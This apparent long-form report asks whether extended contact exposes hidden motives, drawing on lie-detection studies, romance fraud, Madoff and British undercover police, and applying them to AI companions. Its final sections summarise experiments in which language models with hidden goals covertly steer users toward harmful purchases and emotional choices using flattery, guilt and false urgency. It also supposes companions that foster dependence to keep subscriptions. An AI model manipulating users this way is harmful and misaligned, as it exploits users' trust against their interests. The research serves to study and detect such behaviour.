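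Levine reports that suspicion makes people better at catching lies but worse at recognising truths, and that the two effects roughly cancel out. He thinks people do much better when they can check a statement against facts, weigh the speaker's motives or encourage an admission. In *Lie detection in everyday life*, Sánchez, Masip and Herrero (2021) agree that observers outside the laboratory can use this kind of information, and conclude that we can learn very little from laboratory experiments about how people detect real deceptions.

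Truth-default theory suggests that the woman who writes to her companion every night may never question its motives, because pleasant conversations, however many she has, don't trigger suspicion. If she did question them, the most useful facts would be what the company trained the model to do and how it makes its money, and she can't learn those by studying the companion's manner.

### How closeness could make lies harder to catch

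In 1986 Steven McCornack and Malcolm Parks proposed that people get worse at detecting a partner's lies as the relationship develops. According to their model, closeness makes people more confident that they can read their partner. This confidence makes them more likely to assume that the partner is telling the truth, so they miss lies.

Levine and McCornack tested the model on romantic couples in 1992. *A Longitudinal Study of the Development of Emotional Deception Detection* (Morris, Sternglanz and colleagues, 2016) cites in support their finding that people who were more confident they could read their partner showed more truth bias and were less accurate. But experimenters cannot assign people to be close, so couples who differ in closeness may also differ in other ways.

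By contrast, Comadena's *Examinations of the Deception Attribution Process of Friends and Intimates* found that intimates were generally more accurate than friends at detecting both factual and emotional deceptions, which suggests that closeness doesn't reliably make people worse at detecting lies. Wives judged their husbands more accurately than husbands judged their wives, and the quality of the marriage was not significantly related to accuracy.

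*Examining the role of speaker familiarity and statement practice on deception detection*, by Cash, Spenard and Russell, may show why both sides can find support. Participants judged people they already knew, people the experiment had made familiar to them, and strangers. They were more accurate with people they already knew than with strangers, but no more accurate than with the newly familiar speakers. Yet they believed they were most accurate with the people they already knew, so the longer acquaintance added confidence but not accuracy.

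It is also uncertain whether a warning can undo the effect of closeness. In 1990 McCornack and Levine made some members of 107 unmarried couples suspicious, and under certain conditions this substantially improved their detection of a partner's lies. Levine now interprets the experiment differently, saying that the warning reduced truth bias without eliminating it, and that people who detect more lies in such experiments also disbelieve more truths. A partner who is usually honest would be wrongly doubted most often.

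### Confidence that outruns accuracy

In *On "Knowing Your Partner"*, Swann, Silvera and Proske (1995) studied the first link in McCornack and Parks's model, between knowing someone longer and feeling sure about them. They had 103 students interview a person of the opposite sex about sexual history and drug use, topics on which misplaced trust could be dangerous. They told the students that some of the answers would be lies, and half were. Before the interview, some students chatted with the person for ten minutes about coursework and hobbies, while others sat alone.

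The students who had chatted liked the person more and felt they knew them better, but judged the answers no more accurately. Overall, the students were right 52% of the time and thought they were right 70% of the time. They caught only 34% of the lies. In a second experiment, Swann and his colleagues showed students a video of a woman who had HIV and told them there was a 50% chance she was infected. Becoming more familiar with her led students to rate that risk lower. In one version of the video, students spent a minute learning only a little about her background and interests.

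Swann and Gill (1997), in *Confidence and Accuracy in Person Perception*, studied 57 couples who had been dating for three weeks to six years. One partner answered questionnaires about self-esteem, abilities, favourite activities and, for the 46 sexually active couples, sexual history. The other predicted those answers and rated how likely each prediction was to be right. People who were more involved in the relationship were more confident on all four questionnaires, while people who had been together longer were more confident only about sexual history. Neither involvement nor length of relationship made a difference on the main measure of accuracy. Predictors were also overconfident, thinking they had matched their partner's answer exactly on about 22 of 37 activities when they had matched about 11.

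Pairs who never feel they know each other may break up early, which can skew comparisons between couples. Swann and Gill therefore followed 40 students who had just moved in with a roommate they didn't know. Over six weeks, the students' average confidence in their predictions rose from 63% to 70%. Their accuracy rose slightly on the main measure, but not by enough to rule out chance. On a second measure, accuracy fell for two questionnaires and rose for one.

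Swann and Gill think that people's confidence about someone else comes from how rich their picture of that person is. They tested this with 55 people in dating relationships, who answered questions about their partners while a computer timed them and then wrote descriptions of their partners. People in longer or more involved relationships answered faster and wrote fuller, better-connected descriptions, and people with richer pictures were more confident. After accounting for richness, Swann and Gill found that the length and involvement of the relationship had no separate effect on confidence.

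Irrelevant details enrich a person's picture of someone as much as relevant ones. In Swann and Gill's example, learning that a partner gives to charity and goes to church may make someone surer that the partner has had few lovers, although neither fact shows it. The woman with the AI companion knows many details of this kind, such as its favourite films, its jokes and the way it says good night. None of them bears on whether it cares about her, but they make the companion feel well known, and if Swann and Gill are right, that feeling could make her more confident that it does care. They measured people's confidence in predicting answers, so extending their finding to confidence in someone's sincerity is an inference, though the experiment on sexual history suggests that the two kinds of confidence are similar.

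### New friends after one month and six months

The best direct evidence on whether lie detection improves over time comes from two experiments that followed new friends for about five months. Anderson, DePaulo and Ansfield (2002) recruited 52 same-sex pairs of friends and tested them one month and six months into the friendship. One friend told true and invented life stories, and the other judged which were true. Accuracy did not improve overall, but it did improve among pairs who felt close to each other.

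The gain could have had several causes. By the sixth month a close friend knows more about the speaker's life and can tell which stories are implausible. The friend may also have learned to read the speaker's face and voice, or the speaker may have become easier to read. Morris and colleagues, including all three of the original researchers, designed an experiment to remove the effect of knowing about the speaker's life and separate the other two explanations.

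Forty-five pairs of students who had known each other for less than a month took part. One student in each pair, the sender, was filmed watching eight short film clips, half of them funny and half distressing. The sender showed a true reaction to half of the clips and faked the opposite reaction to the rest. The other student, the judge, then watched the recordings and guessed which reactions were faked and whether each clip was funny or distressing. Each judge also watched a stranger from another pair. The recordings contained only facial expressions, so knowing about the friend's life did not help.

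Five months later, the pairs returned and repeated the task with new clips. The judges also rewatched the recordings from the first session. If the judges had become better at reading their friends, they should have done better with the old recordings. If the senders had become easier to read, the judges should have done better only with the new ones. The table shows the share of reactions that the judges correctly identified as real or faked.

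| Judge and sender | First recordings, judged at one month | First recordings, judged again at six months | New recordings, judged at six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close friends | 56% | 56% | 66% |
| Less close friends | 64% | 64% | 60% |
| Judges from close pairs, watching a stranger | 50% | 48% | 38% |
| Judges from less close pairs, watching a stranger | 48% | 50% | 55% |

After five more months of friendship, the close friends scored exactly the same on the old recordings and ten points higher on the new ones. Morris and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from the senders. The judges' accuracy in guessing the type of clip also rose from 57% to 72% with the new recordings, but only to 58% with the old ones.

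The gain in spotting fakes is less certain than the summary makes it sound. The ten-point rise among 25 close pairs is not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.09), though the rise in guessing the clip is. The gap between how well close friends did with each other and with strangers grew from 6 points to 28, but more than half of that growth came from doing worse with strangers, which nobody had predicted. At six months, the close friends' 66% was not clearly better than the 60% of friends who were not especially close.

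Nobody knows what the senders were doing differently. Judges rated them as less expressive in the second session, and Morris and colleagues suspect that they had replaced broad public expressions with subtler, more personal ones. The change does not seem to have been deliberate, because it helped close friends, but not strangers, even when the sender was performing for a stranger. The judges may also have learned something, since knowing a friend's newer manner would not help them read an old recording. Even then, the friend's manner would have had to change for there to be something new to learn.

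People can also deliberately let their friends know that they are lying. Morris and colleagues describe a 1990 experiment by Fleming, Darley and others, in which senders recorded a message about which of four songs to choose. The same recording had to lead their friends to the right song and strangers to the wrong one. Most senders included false personal details that only a friend would notice, and a few used a facial expression that their friends knew from earlier occasions. Only the friends understood these signals.

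If people become readable partly because they relax or because they want a friend to understand them, a partner with something to hide may not become readable, since someone keeping up a pretence has a reason not to relax. Morris and colleagues did not test this, and their senders had nothing to lose. An AI companion may never go through a comparable change. It can pick up a user's private jokes and turns of phrase, and so sound more personal every month, without revealing anything more about what its training rewarded.

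A diary study by DePaulo and Kashy (1998) also suggests that time alone does little to help people detect lies. Participants recorded their everyday lies, and the researchers compared the lies that the other person eventually discovered with those that stayed hidden. Morris and colleagues report that lies were more likely to be discovered in closer relationships, but that how long the two people had known each other and how often they met made no difference.

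### When people would rather not know

People sometimes fail to see what a friend or partner is hiding because seeing it would hurt. William Ickes and Jeffry Simpson proposed a theory of this, motivated inaccuracy, in 1997. They expect people to misread a partner when the partner's thoughts threaten the relationship and the outward signs are ambiguous enough to allow a kinder reading. People can do this without realizing it.

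In an experiment by Eric Anderson (1999), people told their romantic partner and a stranger whether they found somebody else attractive, and sometimes lied. The partners judged these statements less accurately than the strangers did and were more inclined to believe them. The difference was largest when the speaker was hiding an attraction. Knowing the speaker well should have helped the partners, but they also had more reason to hope that the answer was no.

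Fear of the truth may not be the whole explanation. Sternglanz and DePaulo (2004) found that closer friends had more trouble than others in recognising an unpleasant emotion that the friend was trying to hide, even though it didn't threaten the friendship. When the friend wasn't hiding the emotion, closer friends did no worse. Morris and colleagues found something similar with unpleasant emotions caused only by a sad film. Their judges correctly guessed a friend's emotion 76% of the time when the friend showed it openly, but when the friend covered it with a smile, they did no better than when judging a stranger. Morris and colleagues suggest that friends may be respecting each other's privacy, perhaps from habit.

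Such tact often does people good. In DePaulo and Kashy's diary study, 44% of the lies people told their friends were meant to protect the friend's feelings or make the friend feel better, and another 19% to avoid conflict. Someone who saw through all of these lies might have fewer friends. A user has less reason to protect an AI companion's privacy, but she may well have a reason to protect the relationship. If the companion is the only one she talks to about her mother, Ickes and Simpson would expect her to misread evidence that it is trying to keep her subscribed.

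### Where exposure does help

People may be better at judging what someone is disposed to do than at catching a particular lie. This follows from Frank's theory that sincere feeling is hard to fake, which he tested with Gilovich and Regan in 1993. Students who had never met talked for up to half an hour and then played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. They played once, in private, and each predicted the other's choice.

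About 74% of the players cooperated. Among those whose partner had predicted cooperation, about 81% cooperated. Among those whose partner had predicted defection, about 57% defected, more than twice the overall rate of 26%. The students had evidently learned something from half an hour of talk about how a near-stranger would act when nobody could punish them. Predicting this is closer to judging a motive than deciding whether a smile is real is. But the students may not have read each other's characters. Two people who took a dislike to each other might both have expected defection and both defected, making each prediction right without any special insight.

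Paulhus (1998) studied students prone to self-enhancement, or holding an inflated view of oneself, in small discussion groups that met over seven weeks. After the first meeting, the other members saw the self-enhancers as agreeable, well adjusted and competent, but by the end they rated them negatively. They didn't have to catch the self-enhancers in a lie to change their minds. The behaviour that had charmed them at first presumably grew tiresome as they saw more of it.

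Of these results, this one shows most clearly that time can help people judge others, but it depended on conditions that an AI companion can lack. The self-enhancers kept irritating people, possibly because they couldn't help it or didn't notice. A company that trains a companion to increase renewals will tend to remove whatever users find tiresome by the seventh week, because it leads them to cancel. The students also saw how the self-enhancers treated other members of the group, whereas a companion usually talks to one person alone. Finally, the students discovered that someone was unpleasant company, but an AI companion can exploit its users while remaining pleasant.

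### From faces to chat messages

Nearly all of these experiments used faces or voices, but users mostly read what an AI companion writes. Having only text is less of a disadvantage than one might expect. Bond and DePaulo found that judges who saw silent video were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Judges were right 53% of the time with sound alone and 54% with sound and video. In direct comparisons, people who read a transcript did better than people who watched silent video, and no worse than people who could hear the speaker. For lies of this sort, at least, most of the useful information seems to be in the words.

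A language model's words may reveal less than a person's. Bond and DePaulo found that when speakers had time to prepare, their lies were harder to tell from truths and their statements sounded more honest. Cash and colleagues found that people were more likely to believe practised statements, whether true or false. A person improvising a lie may hesitate or leave out details, but a model writes just as fluently whatever goal it has learned.

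The findings about judges should apply to AI companions better than the findings about senders, because the users are still human. They can feel that they know someone when they have only collected details, and they can avoid a conclusion they would hate to reach. It is less certain that they start out believing what they are told, because people may distrust a machine from the outset in a way they don't distrust a new roommate. Experiments between humans can't show how much of that distrust would remain after months of friendly conversation.

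A larger gap is that these experiments mostly test single lies or faked emotions, while a companion whose care is instrumental need not lie at all. It can ask a user how her mother's scan went, or tell her, perhaps rightly, that she deserves a quiet night in. If it says nothing false, even a perfect lie detector would not flag any of its messages. People might detect the companion's goal from which true and kind things it chooses to say, and from whether those choices change when the user talks about spending less time with it. None of these experiments had people look for such a pattern.

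Swann and Gill measured how well people knew a partner in general, but they point out that most people only aim to predict how the partner will behave towards them. This may be much easier, and the user's confidence about it may be better founded. After ten months, the woman has had a lot of practice predicting what her companion will say when she comes home tired, and she can probably do it very well. But she has had no practice predicting what it will say when she tries to leave.

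## How long-running frauds and false relationships were discovered

Outside the laboratory, nobody warns people to expect lies, and a deceiver may have months or years to work. Surveys, court files and victims' own accounts show how people discovered real deceptions. This evidence is patchier than evidence from experiments, but it covers situations no experimenter could arrange, such as sharing a home with a deceiver for years.

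### How people learn of a lie

In *How People Really Detect Lies* (2002), Hee Sun Park, Timothy Levine and colleagues asked students to recall a lie they had discovered and say how they found out. *In their own words* (Junger, Koning and colleagues, 2023) reports that 32% of the students learned the truth from somebody else, 18% from physical evidence and 8% from an unprompted confession. Only 15% caught the lie as it was told. About 60% needed more than a day, and 40% more than a week. Only 2.4% relied solely on how the liar spoke or behaved. Most of the liars were friends, partners or relatives, so the students usually knew the liar well but still needed outside information.

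A liar's manner may matter more in raising suspicion than in exposing the lie. Novotny, Carr and Frank (2018), in *How People Really Suspect and Discover Lies*, proposed that a friend's blush or hesitation first makes people suspicious, and that they then look for proof. They asked some students how they had discovered a lie and others how they had come to suspect one. The liar's behaviour was mentioned by 1% of the students who described a discovery, compared with 43% of those who described a suspicion. *How People Really Suspect Lies*, a reanalysis of their data, agrees that behaviour plays a bigger part in suspicion than in discovery, but disputes that it is the main trigger of suspicion.

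One attempt to repeat Park's result partly failed. Sánchez and Masip (2020), in *Do people detect deception the way they think they do?*, found that 70 students mentioned behaviour more often than outside information, even when describing how they had actually detected lies. All these studies rely on memory, though, and a student who recalls that a friend looked shifty may have decided this only after discovering the lie.

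Sánchez and colleagues reduced that problem by having 25 students report lies as they found them over ten weeks. In 41 of the 67 cases, the student had suspected nothing beforehand, and usually discovered the lie through outside information, such as physical evidence or a remark by a third person. The students detected 43% of the lies within ten minutes, much faster than Park's students, probably because people keeping a diary record small lies that they would otherwise soon forget. The researchers did not check that the statements really were lies.

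Sánchez and colleagues also describe a 2013 experiment that bears more directly on hidden motives. Observers who only watched a speaker judged honesty correctly 51% of the time. Those who also knew what the speaker stood to gain by lying or telling the truth were right 76% of the time, and those who knew only the incentives were right 97% of the time. Incentives must have predicted lying almost perfectly in this experiment, which they rarely do in life. Even so, watching the speaker made people who knew the incentives less accurate.

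### Romance fraud

A romance fraudster pretends to love someone in order to get money. The psychologist Monica Whitty divided the process into stages. *Romance Scams* (Chuang, 2021) summarises them as an invented profile, a period of grooming that can last months or years, and a "sting", in which the fraudster finds excuses to ask for money. *Love as Bait* (Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan, 2025) combines 50 studies into a longer script with nine scenes.

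Many fraudsters work in organised groups, some of which run training sessions and hand out playbooks of suggested messages. The fraudster makes contact on a dating site or social network and soon moves the conversation to a private channel, where the site can't monitor it. The fraudster then sends regular messages, compliments, declarations of love and sometimes gifts. AI agents can now carry out this routine too. The fraudster uses whatever the victim reveals to adjust the invented character, so the two seem to have more and more in common. Most of these frauds last several months, but some end within days, and in extreme cases they have lasted up to eight years.

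The fraudster's first request is often for something small, such as a phone or a passport fee, and later requests tend to involve an emergency. Refusing should help a victim find out whether the fraudster cares about her, since a partner who cared would accept the refusal. The fraudster instead presents the request as a test of her feelings, with lines such as "If you really loved me, you'd do this for me". If she pays to prove her love, she doesn't learn whether he cares about her.

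She would learn more from a refusal, but fraudsters prepare for that as well. Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan report that when victims begin to doubt the story, fraudsters often go back to grooming them, or try guilt, silence or threats to leave. A threat should count heavily against the person who makes it. Renewed tenderness is harder to interpret, because a sincere partner would also try to reassure someone who has doubts.

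Junger and colleagues surveyed a random sample of 2,864 Dutch people about fraud in 2020. Of the 393 victims who answered questions about their most important case, 78% said they had noticed nothing to suggest that it was a fraud. The other 22% had noticed something, either at the time or in hindsight. We can learn little about long relationships from these figures, because most of the victims had been deceived in a purchase, and a fake web shop has to look normal for only a few minutes. Of the 424 victims in the survey, 282 had paid for a product or service that never came or was a scam, while only 20 had given or lent money to somebody who pretended to be in love with them.

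The survey also covered people who had encountered an attempted fraud and not fallen for it. Of 934 such people, 69% said they had recognised it because they knew about that type of fraud, 26% had felt distrust, and 5.5% had been in touch with someone else about it. People who relied on knowledge were less likely to have lost money to fraud that year (a factor of 0.43), while those who relied on distrust, checking or past experience were more likely to have done so (factors of 1.6 or more). This doesn't necessarily mean that distrust or checking is harmful, since people who have just lost money to one fraudster may well be more suspicious of the next.

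One of these results seems to suggest that familiarity helps people detect fraud. When a fraudster posed as a relative or friend who needed money, 47% of the people who recognised the fraud relied on personal knowledge, for instance that a daughter would never ask for money through an app. They could compare the impostor with the person they knew. A romance victim has no such comparison, because the fraudster has played the same character since the first message. Familiarity can help people notice that someone has changed or been replaced by an impostor, but it helps much less when the person was false from the start. Replika's users quickly noticed when their companions turned cold, but that doesn't show they could have judged whether the companions' care was genuine before the change.

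### When victims learn the truth and stay attached

Some victims remain attached to the fraudster after others have told them the truth. Chuang describes a study by Whitty and Tom Buchanan in which most victims found it hard to separate the criminal from the invented lover, even after they learned that the criminal was of a different race or sex. One woman had seen a photograph of the real fraudster and still felt strong affection. She had kept the false picture in her house for a year and could not imagine anyone but the man in it writing the messages to her. Most victims were more upset about losing the relationship than about losing the money.

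A fraudster may also have prepared the victim to dismiss warnings from a bank clerk or relative. Fraudsters often ask victims to keep the relationship secret, on the pretext that outsiders would judge it, so a relative's alarm can seem to prove the fraudster right. In 2025, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority reviewed how banks handled romance fraud and found that some victims had given their banks false reasons for their payments. The fraud can also continue after it is exposed. Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan describe fraudsters who admit everything, say they have since fallen in love for real, and soon start asking for money again.

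They also report that nearly 59,000 Americans lost an estimated $697.3 million to romance fraud in 2024, or about $12,000 each. In the Netherlands, 264 people with registered losses in 2023 lost an average of nearly €29,000. The real totals are probably higher, since many victims are too ashamed to tell anyone.

When a victim stops paying, some fraudsters turn to blackmail and others stop replying. Either response shows that the affection depended on the money, as it does with Pettit's gold-diggers. This is a reliable test of motive, but victims learn the result only after they have lost money.

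### Bernard Madoff and the value of a clean record

Bernard Madoff, a respected New York stockbroker, won his clients' trust more by appearing to keep his promises than by showing affection. For at least sixteen years he kept their money in a bank account instead of investing it, paid withdrawals out of other clients' deposits, and sent out statements of trades that had never happened. He reported steady but unspectacular profits. He turned away some would-be clients, which made those he accepted feel privileged, and he paid promptly when clients wanted their money back.

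A worried client could therefore try a test that seemed decisive, which was to ask for some money back. Madoff passed it repeatedly, because each payment did him far less harm than the panic that a refusal would have caused. He was in much the same position as the enemy in Sobel's model, who tells the truth as long as being trusted is worth more to him than lying. But during the 2008 financial crisis many clients asked at once, for a total of about $7 billion, which he didn't have. That December he confessed to his sons, who reported him, and the FBI arrested him the next day.

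Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst in Boston, had worked out years earlier that the method Madoff claimed to use could not have produced such steady profits. His employer had asked him to copy the strategy. He wasn't a client and had no friendship with Madoff to protect. In 2000 he first wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. Its inspector general later reported that the agency had received six substantial complaints since 1992 and had never checked with an independent party whether Madoff's trades took place.

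Like Madoff, an AI companion could pass this kind of test at little cost. If the woman says she would like a week off and the companion cheerfully agrees, the company loses almost nothing and may keep her as a customer for another year.

### Undercover police officers and the women they deceived

British undercover police provide the closest human parallel to an AI system whose care serves another goal for years. The Metropolitan Police formed the Special Demonstration Squad in 1968 and the National Public Order Intelligence Unit in 1999. Both sent officers to live among political activists under false names, often for years. Some male officers began sexual relationships with women in or near the groups they were watching, and a few moved in with the women.

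Kate Wilson, an environmental campaigner, met a man who called himself Mark Stone soon after she moved to Nottingham in October 2003. They were lovers until February 2005, when she left for Barcelona, and remained close and affectionate friends until October 2010, when she learned that he was Mark Kennedy, a married police officer with children. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Wilson v The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis & Anor* (2021) records that the police admitted this was "an abuse of trust of the highest order" and amounted to inhuman and degrading treatment.

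Wilson was close to Kennedy for seven years without discovering his real identity. Another partner, whom the press calls Lisa, discovered it by accident after about six years with him. On holiday with him in Italy in 2010, she found a passport with his photograph and the name Mark Kennedy. Friends looked for a birth record for Mark Stone, the name he had been using, and couldn't find one. When they confronted him that October, he admitted that he had been a police officer. According to The Week's *A public inquiry is laying bare decades' worth of dubious tactics*, the discovery led to the collapse of a trial of environmental activists and to revelations about other such relationships.

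Helen Steel had to discover much more for herself. *Spycops* (Foot, 2026) reports what she told a public inquiry about John Dines, an officer who had become treasurer of her campaign group. She described looking at a photograph from their holiday in the Outer Hebrides, taken on what had seemed one of the happiest days of her life, with somebody "who I loved, and who I thought loved me". Now she could not understand the way he was looking at the camera. What she had learned about him had changed how she saw the photograph. Much of what victims say they noticed may likewise be something they recognised only in hindsight.

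Dines left in 1992, apparently during a breakdown, and Steel went looking for him because she was worried. She found a birth certificate for John Barker, the name he had used, which seemed to support his story. Then she found a death certificate showing that the real John Barker had died at the age of eight. Officers in the squad often took the identities of dead children so that anyone who checked would find a birth record. The Undercover Policing Inquiry's *Tranche 1 Interim Report* (2023) leaves the effects of this practice on the children's families, and of the relationships on the women, to a later report.

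Dines's departure should have revealed his motive by the definitions used here, because his care stopped when the police no longer needed him in the group, though Steel still needed it. But Pettit's account makes an exception for a friend who is no longer able to act. A breakdown would fit that exception, so Dines had given Steel a reason to go on thinking well of him.

Other women found out in other ways. Campaign Opposing Police Surveillance, a group of people the police spied on, reports Donna McLean's evidence in its *UCPI Daily Report, 24 Feb 2026* (2026).

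| Officer and partner | Length of the relationship | How she learned the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Kennedy and Lisa | About six years | She found his passport while they were together |
| Mark Kennedy and Kate Wilson | Over a year, then more than five years of friendship | Other activists exposed him |
| John Dines and Helen Steel | About two years | She searched public records after he vanished |
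| Carlo Soracchi and Donna McLean | Two years, living together | Friends told her in 2015, ten years after it ended |
| Bob Lambert and "Jacqui" | Several years, with a son | She saw his picture in a newspaper more than 20 years later |

Only Lisa found out while the relationship was still going on. Time helped her because years of shared life gave Kennedy more chances to leave a passport where she could find it. A human spy has a body, a real name and often another family, and any of these can leave traces that a partner will come across. An AI companion has no such second life, so evidence of a hidden goal is more likely to be in the company's files, where no user will find it by accident.

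### Whether the officers' affection was real

Some of the officers may have meant part of what they said. Kennedy claimed after his exposure that he had loved one of the women. He had an obvious reason to claim this, and he had sexual relationships with at least 11 women while undercover, according to *Landmark ‘Spycops’ Judgment Finds Multiple Human Rights Violations By The Police*, by the solicitors' firm Hodge Jones & Allen. Another officer, Jim Boyling, married a woman he had deceived undercover and had two children with her. An officer can be fond of a woman and still report on her, and in that case only some of his kindness would continue after the job ended.

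Kennedy's conduct offers a partial test of this. He left the police early in 2010 but kept living as Mark Stone among the same people, with Lisa as his partner. His affection seemed to continue after the job that rewarded it had ended, but press reports also linked him to a private security firm in those months, which could have given him a new reason to stay close to activists. Lisa knew much less than this, and even an outsider who knows all of it can't be sure what he felt.

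Even if he loved her, he was hiding the fact she most needed to decide whether to be with him. Similarly, an AI companion could have learned something close to real concern for its users while its operator used what they confided to sell them things. A user who correctly sensed that concern could wrongly conclude that she was safe.

The people who could have told Wilson the truth worked for the police. The police admitted to the Tribunal that Kennedy's supervising officer knew he had a close personal relationship with her and should have asked whether it was sexual. Logs from the first months of the relationship were missing. The Tribunal reasoned that only the police could know how information had passed around the unit, so they had to explain this convincingly. Where they called no witness who could, it drew its own inferences. A companion app user also depends on the company for the truth,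 but has no tribunal to make it hand over the app's instructions and training targets.

### Deceptions missing from the record

Wilson's case is a rare record of deceptions that the victim had not discovered. Bruce, Versteeg and colleagues note in a legal commentary that she later learned that at least five other undercover officers had watched her over more than ten years. If Kennedy's friends had never exposed him, she might not have heard of any of them, and her name would not appear in any court file. Such records leave out deceivers who were never caught, so they make exposure look more likely than it is.

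Surveys also miss deception that hasn't been discovered. Park and colleagues asked only about lies that students had discovered, so their figures can't show what share of lies people discover. Victims who still believed their relationship was real at the time of the Dutch survey would not have reported a romance fraud.

The records also leave out people who sensed something wrong and left early, which makes targets look less perceptive than they are. Suppose 1,000 people receive a romance fraudster's first messages. In the first week, 950 stop replying because something seems wrong, and the other 50 lose money without noticing anything. The police would hear mainly from the 50, so their files would include almost nobody who noticed, although 95% did. Junger and colleagues did question people who had avoided a fraud, but only 12 of the 958 described an attempt at dating fraud. Similarly, a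 woman who disliked an undercover officer on sight and kept away from him has no reason to give evidence to an inquiry.

Fraud files don't record how often the 950 also walk away from sincere admirers, so counting them would not be enough to show that they have good judgement.

Because these gaps bias any estimate in opposite directions, nobody can work out from such cases how often long contact exposes a false partner. The cases do show that a person can live with a deceiver for years and not know it. They are also fairly good evidence of how deceptions are discovered, because documents, third parties and sudden departures recur in cases that otherwise have little in common. Documents may be overrepresented, though, because a discovery that rests on a document is easier to prove, and so more likely to reach a court, than one that rests on a feeling.

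Which deceptions become publicly known also depends on who keeps investigating. The Undercover Policing Inquiry traces its origin to investigations by journalists and activists, including deceived women, and to revelations by a former officer, Peter Francis. In August 2026, IBTimes UK's *UK Police Spies Who Infiltrated Activist Groups Could Face Charges* (2026) reported that prosecutors had begun to review evidence against officers who deceived women into relationships. By November, the inquiry's future was in dispute. Campaign Opposing Police Surveillance's *Spycops Survivors' Damning Report on State's Bid to Stop Inquiry* (2026) accuses the Home Office of rigging a consultation to justify shutting the inquiry down.

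Nobody has held an inquiry of this kind into companion apps, and the users who leave early are just as hard to count. A user who quits in the second week because the companion's affection felt hollow seldom writes about it, and the company may see only that she cancelled.

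## Single-conversation experiments with AI systems that have a hidden goal

Researchers who plant a deception themselves can count the cases that nobody discovers, which don't appear in court files or fraud surveys. In the usual experiment with an AI system, some people talk to a language model whose hidden instructions contain a goal, such as steering the user toward a particular product, and others talk to the same model without that goal. The researchers then compare what the two groups choose or believe, and look for signs of suspicion.

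The group with the honest model shows how many suspicions are false alarms. The number of suspicions reported also depends on how researchers collect them. Some wait for participants to volunteer a suspicion, which probably misses a few. Others ask directly whether the system was biased, which may suggest the idea to people who hadn't thought of it.

### Advice about purchases and about feelings

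Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, asked 233 people to talk through invented dilemmas with OpenAI's GPT-4o. About half had to choose a product to buy, such as a fitness tracker. The rest had to choose how to handle an emotional problem, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each dilemma came with one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases were a product that probably didn't exist, one that exceeded the budget, and one with a low price but an expensive subscription. For emotional problems, the harmful options were withdrawing, venting without solving anything, and blaming oneself.

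Participants rated the four options, talked to the AI for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. A neutral agent was instructed to serve the participant's interests. A manipulative agent was instructed to steer the participant toward one of the harmful options, with 100 points for succeeding, 50 for any other harmful option and none for the good one. A third agent had the same goal and a list of eleven tactics from the psychological literature, including flattery, guilt and false urgency. All three agents had the participant's personality scores.

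Afterwards, participants answered open questions about whether the agent had been helpful and what they thought of it. Sabour and his colleagues counted everyone who mentioned an apparent hidden motive, but never asked about one directly.

| Dilemma and agent | Harmful shifts | Called the agent helpful | Mentioned signs of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase, neutral | 28% | 98% | 0% |
| Purchase, hidden goal | 61% | 87% | 13% |
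| Purchase, hidden goal and tactics | 60% | 79% | 29% |
| Emotional, neutral | 13% | 87% | 3% |
| Emotional, hidden goal | 42% | 86% | 8% |
| Emotional, hidden goal and tactics | 41% | 76% | 10% |

A harmful shift is a move from the good option to a harmful one, or from one harmful option to another. The harmful-shift column counts decisions, and each person made three. The other columns count people.

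Around 82% of the people who talked to a manipulative agent called it helpful. Sabour and colleagues describe this as comparable to the neutral agent, which is mostly fair. But in the purchase dilemmas, 98% called the neutral agent helpful, compared with 79% for the agent that used tactics. Chance wouldn't easily produce a gap that large, so some people probably sensed that something was wrong. Adding tactics to the hidden goal didn't produce more harmful shifts. It may have made the manipulation easier to notice, though the rise from 13% to 29% could be chance.

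When suspicion appeared in the purchase dilemmas, it was reliable. Sixteen of the 76 people with a manipulative agent mentioned a hidden motive, and none of the 40 with the neutral agent did. A lack of suspicion was much less informative. If a user starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that an agent has a hidden goal, and then notices nothing suspicious, on these figures she should lower her estimate only to 44%. On the figures from the emotional dilemmas, she should lower it only to 48%.

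That calculation counts everyone who didn't mention a motive as not having noticed one. Some participants may have felt pushed but not bothered to write it down, or may have assumed this was just how the product worked. The true rate of recognition could be higher. In the AI Watchdog experiment, users also rarely flagged manipulation.

### Why emotional support may hide a motive better

Sabour and his colleagues conclude that the agents' influence was more covert in the emotional dilemmas. The evidence for this is weak. In those dilemmas, only seven of the 78 people with a manipulative agent mentioned a hidden motive, compared with one of the 39 with the neutral agent, and chance could explain that difference. But there are good reasons to expect the conclusion to hold.

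Users can check advice about a purchase against facts such as the price. If a user has told the agent her budget and it praises something more expensive, she can see the conflict. Advice to stay at home for a while after a quarrel can't be checked against a price, and a good friend might well say the same thing.

The tactics also look more like kindness in the emotional dilemmas than in the purchase dilemmas. In 46% of its replies about emotional dilemmas, the agent with tactics tried to attach pleasant feelings to the option it was promoting, compared with 30% of its replies about purchases. It used false urgency, a familiar sales tactic, in 3% of its replies about purchases and 0.3% of its replies about emotional dilemmas, so a user watching for that kind of pressure would rarely have seen it.

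Sabour and his colleagues also point out that consumers are sceptical of advertisers because they know advertisers are selling, whereas few people would look for a sales motive in emotional support. Their example is an agent that encourages someone to withdraw from others to relieve stress, when its real aim is to make the person dependent or to promote a premium subscription.

Participants kept the good option more often in the emotional dilemmas (30% of decisions) than in the purchases (13%). Sabour and his colleagues suggest that people rely more on their own intuition in such dilemmas and are less susceptible to an AI's advice. But harmful shifts were less common in the emotional dilemmas even with the neutral agent. Compared with that agent, a hidden goal raised the rate of harmful shifts by about 29 percentage points in the emotional dilemmas and 32 in the purchases. People were therefore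 steered almost as easily in the emotional dilemmas, and they noticed it less.

The participants in this experiment each played an imaginary person rather than seeking comfort for themselves, and the researchers had excluded anyone with a mental or physical illness, for good ethical reasons. Someone in a real quarrel with a friend would know far more about that friend, which might help her reject bad advice. But she might also be much more grateful to be told she was right to stay away.

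### A bookshop assistant with something to sell

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) gave 2,012 regular e-book readers a small real stake by letting each choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500 titles. A computer picked a fifth of the displayed books at random to count as "sponsored".

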